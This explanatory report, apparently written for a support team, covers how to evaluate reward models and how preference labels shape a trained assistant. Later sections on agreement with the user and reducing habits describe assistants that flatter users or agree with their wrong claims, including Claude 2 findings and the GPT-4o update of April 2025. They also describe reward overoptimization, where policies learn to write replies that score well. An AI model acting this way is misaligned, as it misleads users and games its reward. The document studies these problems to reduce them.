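Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, cleaned the test sets of Anthropic's comparisons by having GPT-4 choose between the replies in each pair four times. They kept pairs on which it made the same choice at least three times, replacing the original label if it differed, and dropped pairs on which it split evenly. They also removed pairs in which the two replies were identical or the preferred reply was empty or toxic. On the cleaned tests, several widely used reward models did no better than guessing. One of them, Beaver-7B, was right on 25% of the helpfulness comparisons. But the cleaned labels record GPT-4's preferences, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement with GPT-4.

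### Baselines to beat

If the team's agents chose the longer reply in 310 of the 500 comparisons, always picking the longer reply would score 62% without any training, so a reward model with 65% accuracy is only three points better. The team should also report accuracy separately for comparisons in which the shorter reply won, since a model that simply scores longer replies higher will get those wrong.

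The other essential baseline is an untrained language model acting as judge. Nandakishore tested both baselines on public benchmarks, along with the 8-billion-parameter reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2*:

| | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Longer reply | 44.1% | 22.3% | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 67.5% | 67.6% | 61.1% |
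| Untrained Qwen3-32B | 86.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 61.5% |
| Trained reward model | 97.6% | 87.6% | 92.3% | 76.4% |

Choosing the longer reply scores below chance on these benchmarks because the correct reply is more often the shorter one. Longer replies may well be correct more often in the support team's data.

The untrained judges had to answer briefly, without reasoning first. Longer reasoning seems to help such judges considerably, so a fair baseline should allow it. It should also run the judge with the replies in both orders and give half credit when the verdict changes. When Nandakishore swapped the replies, Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 22% of items and the reward model on 0.2%.

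### The public benchmarks in late 2026

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used test of reward models, with nearly 3,000 prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse reply. The strongest models now score above 95%. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA note that a model can identify the correct solutions in the mathematics section by their format, because correct solutions put the final answer in a box and wrong ones put it after a heading. They also note that GPT-4 chose the better reply for some of the hard chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

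RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores the correct reply higher regardless of style. It has 1,327 items at three levels of difficulty (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Diffusion Reward Models*). On the hard level, the wrong reply has the more attractive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from the generation before V2 that scored 88.9% on the easy level and 42.1% on the hard level, below the 50% expected from guessing.

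JudgeBench tests whether a model can pick the correct reply from a pair. It has only 620 pairs, so a score of 77% has a confidence interval of more than ±3 points, and many leads on its leaderboard are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Five of its six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic, and in these the reward model must pick the one good reply among four. The sixth part has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than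 on the original.

Top scores have since risen. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, the best version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2 and 96.0% on RM-Bench. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports JudgeBench scores of up to 93.1% for a judging system with a customized set-up and 85.2% for the best system without one. An untrained Qwen3.5-27B judge scored 81.1% on RewardBench 2, 89.8% on RM-Bench and 80.8% on JudgeBench, so a team with few labels has a strong baseline to beat.

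For a support line, these benchmarks are mainly useful for choosing a backbone or an open reward model to start from. Running all of them may add little. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.96 to 0.98, though including some very bad models raised those figures.

### Does higher accuracy give a better assistant?

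A reward model with a higher benchmark score is usually better at best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. They used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones produced too many correct answers for the choice to matter much, so the correlation may be lower for a team whose assistant is already good.

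Reinforcement learning gave different results. Malik and colleagues used each of the 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an open assistant. Before this training, Tulu 3 8B averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weak ones, Tulu backbone | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Nine decent ones, Tulu backbone | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
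| Two trained on other prompts, Tulu backbone | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three with a Llama backbone | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

When used to train an assistant, very inaccurate reward models did harm or helped little, but among the nine decent ones, accuracy varied by 19 points with almost no effect on the assistant. The three most accurate models were the best at choosing among finished answers but barely improved the assistant in training. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the three models being built on a different base model from the assistant's, and they advise teams to copy a top-scoring model's training recipe instead of downloading the model.

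Liu and colleagues trained policies with four reward models, which had accuracies of 46%, 70%, 72% and 78% on their mixed test set. The policies ranked in the same order as the reward models, but the 46% model was very bad. Among top models, however, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the results of training.

### When an accurate model teaches slowly

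Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose the assistant sends the better of two replies with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, and training adjusts $\theta$. The average score then rises with $\theta$ at the rate

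$$p(1-p)(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}}).$$

At $p = 0.5$, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a rate of 0.2, and scores of 0.51 and 0.50 give 0.0025. Both pairs rank the replies correctly, but the assistant learns 80 times more slowly from the second. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in scores across the replies the assistant is likely to write. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this lower bound tenfold.

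Multiplying all the scores by 80 would fix the two-reply example, so the experiments put every reward model on the same scale. Rescaling can't help a reward model if none of its large score gaps are between replies the assistant actually writes. For example, a reward model that sharply separates rude replies from polite ones gives nearly equal scores to everything a polite assistant writes, though it could work well for training a ruder assistant.

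To test this, the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, then compressed them without changing their order. The compressed version was perfectly accurate, but it improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than models that were right on only 59% to 66% of the policy's own replies. Over the first pass through the data, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including the artificial one, so they don't show that accuracy is generally useless. In longer training, the less accurate models stopped helping sooner, and some could start to make the policy worse.

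Accuracy on other models' replies was also a poor guide. A reward model trained only on such replies was 76% accurate on them but only 59% accurate on the policy's own replies. This is another reason to build the test set from the current assistant's drafts. The support team can check the variance without any labels by scoring 16 drafts for each of 200 dialogues with each candidate reward model, putting the scores on a common scale, and comparing the typical spread per dialogue.

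Accuracy can also mislead about which reward model will train the better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with two kinds of judge. Judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate on a fixed test, but judges that answered at once produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the other policy peaked at 961. The ratings came from a learned evaluator that also answered at once, which may have favoured policies trained with the same kind of judge, and a follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

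### Best-of-N judged blind

The easiest direct check, which requires no policy training, is to use the reward model to choose replies and ask people whether they are better. The assistant writes 16 drafts for each of 200 new dialogues, and agents compare the highest-scoring draft with one chosen at random from the rest. The agents see the two drafts in random order, without knowing which one scored highest, and none of them should have labelled the reward model's training data.

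Two hundred single judgments give about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. The team could free up the annotation time for them by cutting the test set from 500 comparisons to 433, which widens its interval only from ±4.0 to ±4.3 points. A second round could compare the reward model's choice with the untrained judge's, using only dialogues where the two differ.

A good result is evidence for using best-of-16 on the support line. It is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning, since the reward models with Llama backbones passed this kind of test and then produced poor policies when used for training. If agents prefer the chosen draft in 120 of the 200 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate is 53% to 67%. A senior agent should read the 80 dialogues where the chosen draft lost before any training starts, because training would reinforce drafts like those.

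## How the labels shape the trained assistant's behaviour

An assistant can pick up its annotators' habits. Suppose the support team preferred the longer reply in 60% of its comparisons. The longer replies may have more often included a step that the shorter ones left out, or tired agents may have mistaken length for effort. The labels look the same in both cases, and a reward model that measures only length would be 60% accurate on them.

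Optimization then lengthens every reply, including those where a short answer was better. If the assistant's drafts averaged 120 words, with a standard deviation of 30, and the score depended only on length, best-of-16 would select replies averaging about 173 words. With a correlation of just 0.16 between score and length, the average would be about 128. Reinforcement learning can lengthen replies much further, because once 128 words is normal, the policy also writes some drafts of 180 words, and the longer drafts again tend to score best.

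### From a lean in the labels to a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how optimization changes the share of replies that have any given habit. Written in odds, their result for training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{average of } e^{\text{score}/\beta} \text{ over replies with the habit}}{\text{average of } e^{\text{score}/\beta} \text{ over replies without it}}.$$

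Suppose that when customers name the wrong fault, the assistant agrees with them 30% of the time. If agreeing replies all score 0.5 higher than the others and $\beta$ is 0.5, training raises that rate to 54%. With $\beta$ at 0.25, it reaches 76%.

A few very high scores can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, and the tenth, which is warm and fluent, scores 3. Agreeing replies score lower on average, and light optimization ($\beta = 2$) reduces their share from 30% to 26%. Strong optimization ($\beta = 0.5$) raises it to 71%, because the policy learns to write warm, fluent agreeing replies.

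If the reward model fits the annotators' preferences perfectly, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing one. Suppose they choose it 55% of the time on nine pairs out of ten and only 10% of the time on the tenth. The average gap is then −0.04, close to zero. Annotators who firmly reject the worst cases of agreement can therefore offset a mild preference for agreement elsewhere.

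### What label noise does to the policy

Scattered mistakes don't consistently favour one kind of reply, so they mostly make the reward model weaker rather than biased. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect of such mistakes in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of summaries and pairs of dialogue replies, made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, and trained a 770-million-parameter policy on each version of the data with DPO.

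Below 30% noise, adding 10 points of noise lowered the policy's win rate against its starting version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained policy still won more than half the time. The results were similar whether the errors fell on random pairs or mostly on close ones. Liu and colleagues reprint these curves in *How Humans Help LLMs* to argue for closer monitoring of annotators, but they did not repeat the experiment.

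*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) is the closest to a replication, though it uses reward models, which DPO does without. Wu reversed up to half the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training comparisons. Pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. But the average score gap between preferred and rejected replies halved at 16% noise for a backbone with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for one with 2 billion. The benefit of choosing the highest-scoring of 64 drafts shrank as noise rose and vanished at 50%, even though the noisy models' own scores kept rising with the number of drafts. The judge was a reward model trained on the original labels, and Wu trained no policies, so the effect in actual use is uncertain, but a team that tracks only accuracy could miss most of the damage.

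Wu also found that reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than reversing those on the clearest 30%. This is surprising because the Bradley–Terry loss gives the most weight to mistakes on clear pairs. The finding needs repeating on larger backbones.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on the task. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the labels with coin flips, making about a quarter of all labels wrong, and a reward model's RewardBench score fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Scores fell most on hard chat and reasoning, and little on safety. A support line's diagnoses are probably closer to hard chat and reasoning.

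Real datasets are hard to place on these curves because estimates of their noise can differ widely. For Anthropic's comparisons, Wu infers 10% to 15% noise from published agreement figures, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. The support team's rate of about 16% would put it on the flat part, although 3,333 comparisons average out mistakes less well than 160,000. With noise that low, the team probably gains more by looking for mistakes its agents share than by looking for the remaining scattered ones.

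*Elephant in the Room* found that more accurate reward models did not produce better policies on every measure. A reward model with 71% accuracy produced a more helpful policy than one with 80%. Liu and colleagues also compared reward-model scores with people's ratings of a trained assistant's replies. GPT-J, which had 67% accuracy on the mixed test, gave scores that tracked the human ratings poorly, while a 34-billion-parameter model with 80% accuracy tracked them reasonably well. If a team uses a weak reward model both to train the assistant and to grade it, the scores may rise without people finding the replies any better.

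### Length, formatting and confidence

Favouring long replies is the easiest habit to measure. With Anthropic's original labels, the correlation between score and length in Wu's smaller reward model was 0.16. It rose to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed. Reversing half the labels left no information in them, but the scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length. Random labels can't favour long replies, so part of this habit probably comes from the network and its training.

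People also contribute, because annotators in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2 disagreed about length more often than anything else. But the near-zero correlation between helpfulness and verbosity ratings in HelpSteer2 suggests that annotators can learn to separate length from quality.

A confident tone is harder to guard against because it affects what annotators notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked annotators to mark errors in replies that language models had written to be more or less assertive. Annotators marked fewer factual errors in the assertive replies than they should have. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model more assertive. On a support line, annotators may prefer "Your power supply has failed" to "It could be the power supply" even when both are guesses.

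According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), working conditions can also create habits that agreement checks miss, because raters on the same schedule may be in the same state when they judge. If all twelve agents label at the end of a shift, they may all favour whichever reply is easier to skim.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when the facts don't justify it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues traced it to human judgments in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, then used logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from those features. The predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as those of a 52-billion-parameter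 reward model trained on the same data, so the features captured much of what influenced the annotators' choices.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a preferred reply, though not always the best. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It gave a persuasive reply that agreed with the user a higher score than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Human annotators who did not hold the misconception and had no internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions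 got harder.

During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to give biased feedback on users' work and to repeat their mistakes, but best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made some forms of sycophancy less common. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons can't be its only source.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar mixture in public reward models. They used many questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first answer. For each question, the models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of questions. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

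### Annotators' choices and users' ratings

A user may be right, so agreement is often the correct reply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when they examined three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one.

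| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Annotators playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the lean towards agreement was strongest where agreement was usually justified, which weakens the simple explanation that annotators reward flattery. Chatbot Arena users favoured agreement most where it was least justified, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels without training reward models on them, but they warn that a model can still learn the wrong rule from justified agreement. If customers are right in nearly all the labelled dialogues, a model can predict the labels well by favouring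 agreement with the customer, even though this rule fails when a customer is about to replace a working router.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent annotators do, because the people who wrote the prompts often hold the mistaken belief that the reply agrees with. Nobody has tested this by having both groups rate the same replies to the same prompts. Annotators can follow a rule against rewarding agreement, but customers who click a thumbs-up have no guidelines and may not know for days whether the advice worked.

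OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case involving user ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered users and also encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

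Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results with each change removed, so how much the thumbs signal contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. The episode provides little evidence about trained annotators, whose judgments may have been part of the signal that limited sycophancy.

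### Why small datasets are more exposed

Chance alone makes some irrelevant features look useful, and the effect is larger in small datasets. Suppose there are 100 unrelated features, such as whether a reply contains a question mark or starts with the customer's name, and the two replies in every pair differ on each one. In 100,000 comparisons, the most lopsided feature would typically predict the preferred reply about 50.4% of the time. The figure rises to about 52% in 3,333 comparisons and 58% in 300. By this measure, the support team's whole dataset is fairly safe, but its 60 comparisons on medical alarms are not, because the figure there is about 68%.

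The other problem is that small datasets contain few useful examples of rare cases. Customers might insist on a wrong diagnosis in 3% of dialogues, and in a quarter of those, one draft might agree with the customer while the other corrects them. If so, the team's 3,333 comparisons would include about 25 useful examples, and a set of 300 would include about two.

One advantage of a small dataset is that people can read it. An agent can count how often the longer, more apologetic or more agreeable reply wins, then read the comparisons behind any imbalance. The guidelines can also include instructions to correct the imbalance, such as ignoring extra length that doesn't help the customer.

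Vague guidelines can teach an assistant to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, and the instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". For each value, they trained one small policy with an AI judge that followed the instructions and another with a judge that followed the opposite instructions. Emphasizing the value led to more unjustified agreement for all 20 values, with an average of 39.9%, compared with 36.9% under the opposite instructions. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, a team that tells its agents to reward supportive replies should add that correcting a customer can be supportive.

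Asking agents to explain their choices may not reveal a habit. Wu asked 50 people to choose between replies, then sometimes showed them the rejected reply as though they had chosen it. They did not object in 91% of 200 cases, and in 42 cases they justified the supposed choice with details from the rejected reply. The team should keep both replies on screen when it asks for a reason.

### Reducing the habits

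**Balanced pairs.** If the longer reply wins 2,000 of the team's comparisons and the shorter one wins 1,333, the team can give the second group 1.5 times the weight. Length alone then no longer predicts which reply wins, and the uneven weights lose about as much information as discarding 4% of the labels. *RRM* (2025) balances many features at once by adding pairs in which the original winner and the original loser are each labelled better than a reply written for a different question. Long or heavily formatted replies then appear about equally often among winners and losers. This raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score from 80.6% to 84.2%, and the length-adjusted win rate of a policy trained with it from 33% to 52%.

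Agreement depends on what a particular customer said, so replies to other questions can't balance it. To balance it, senior agents need to write dialogues in which the customer is wrong and similar ones in which the customer is right. Without the dialogues in which the customer is right, the assistant may learn to contradict everyone. Similarly, the reward model trained on corrected refusal labels in *WILDREWARD* became worse at recognizing helpful answers to harmless requests.

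In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) change the loss instead of the data. They measure features of each reply that can act as shortcuts, such as length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy, using GPT-4o for the ones a program can't count. Their loss penalises any correlation between these features and the scores within a batch. It also requires a slightly larger score gap when the two replies have similar features, since a shortcut can't explain the choice between them.

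Ye and colleagues penalised correlations between a reward model's scores and length, tone and sycophancy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone, this raised the RewardBench score from 83.6% to 87.8% and reduced the correlations almost to zero. But the version built on Llama 3.1 scored only 46.9% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where guessing gets 50%, so some reliance on style remained. They trained on eight pooled datasets and did not test a small one. With 32 comparisons per batch, even an irrelevant feature would show a correlation of around 0.13 by chance, and the penalty would push the model to correct for it. The method can also remove a real preference, such as customers' wish for longer instructions when they replace a router.

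Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. The smallest amount that stops training from increasing such agreement is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio in their formula, or 0.86 in the example with the warm and fluent replies and $\beta = 0.5$. They have not tested the penalty in full training. The penalty also needs a program that can detect both the false claim and the agreement, and a policy could learn to agree in ways the program misses.

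**Reward model ensembles.** A team can train several reward models with different random seeds and use the lowest of their scores, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods in simulations, including some with 25% label noise. The ensembles almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N sampling, and did the same in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not remove it, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. For example, if longer replies won 60% of the training comparisons, every member will probably have learned to favour length. Ensembles are better suited to handling chance patterns in a small dataset, because the members are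 more likely to disagree about them.

Light optimization, with a small KL budget, limits how far any habit can grow, and in the example with the warm and fluent replies it changed the direction of the habit. But if agreeing replies score higher on average, even a small amount of optimization makes agreement more common. A stronger KL penalty also doesn't repair bad labels. When Gao and colleagues raised the KL weight on noisy data, the policies generally did no better, and some did worse. Keeping only pairs on which the gold reward model was at least 80% confident helped more, even though this removed over half the data, but it didn't help when errors fell on pairs at random. A real team would also have to estimate that confidence without a gold model.

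After some training, agents can compare the new assistant's drafts and mark down a habit that has grown too strong. Updating on fresh replies accounted for much of the gain in Google DeepMind's simulations of efficient data collection. Comparing new drafts works less well when they all share the habit. If both replies run to 170 words, agents can't indicate by choosing between them that 60 would have been enough, so the team should add a shortened version or a draft from the old assistant to some pairs. Agents who have the same habit themselves will also approve it again.

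For that reason, the team also needs a test that doesn't depend on which replies people prefer. Senior agents can write 100 dialogues in which the customer insists on a wrong diagnosis, and keep them out of training. Before and after each update, the team can count how many of these dialogues end with the assistant accepting the wrong diagnosis. If the count rises from 10 to 25, the team should hold the update back, even if customers rate the new replies more highly.
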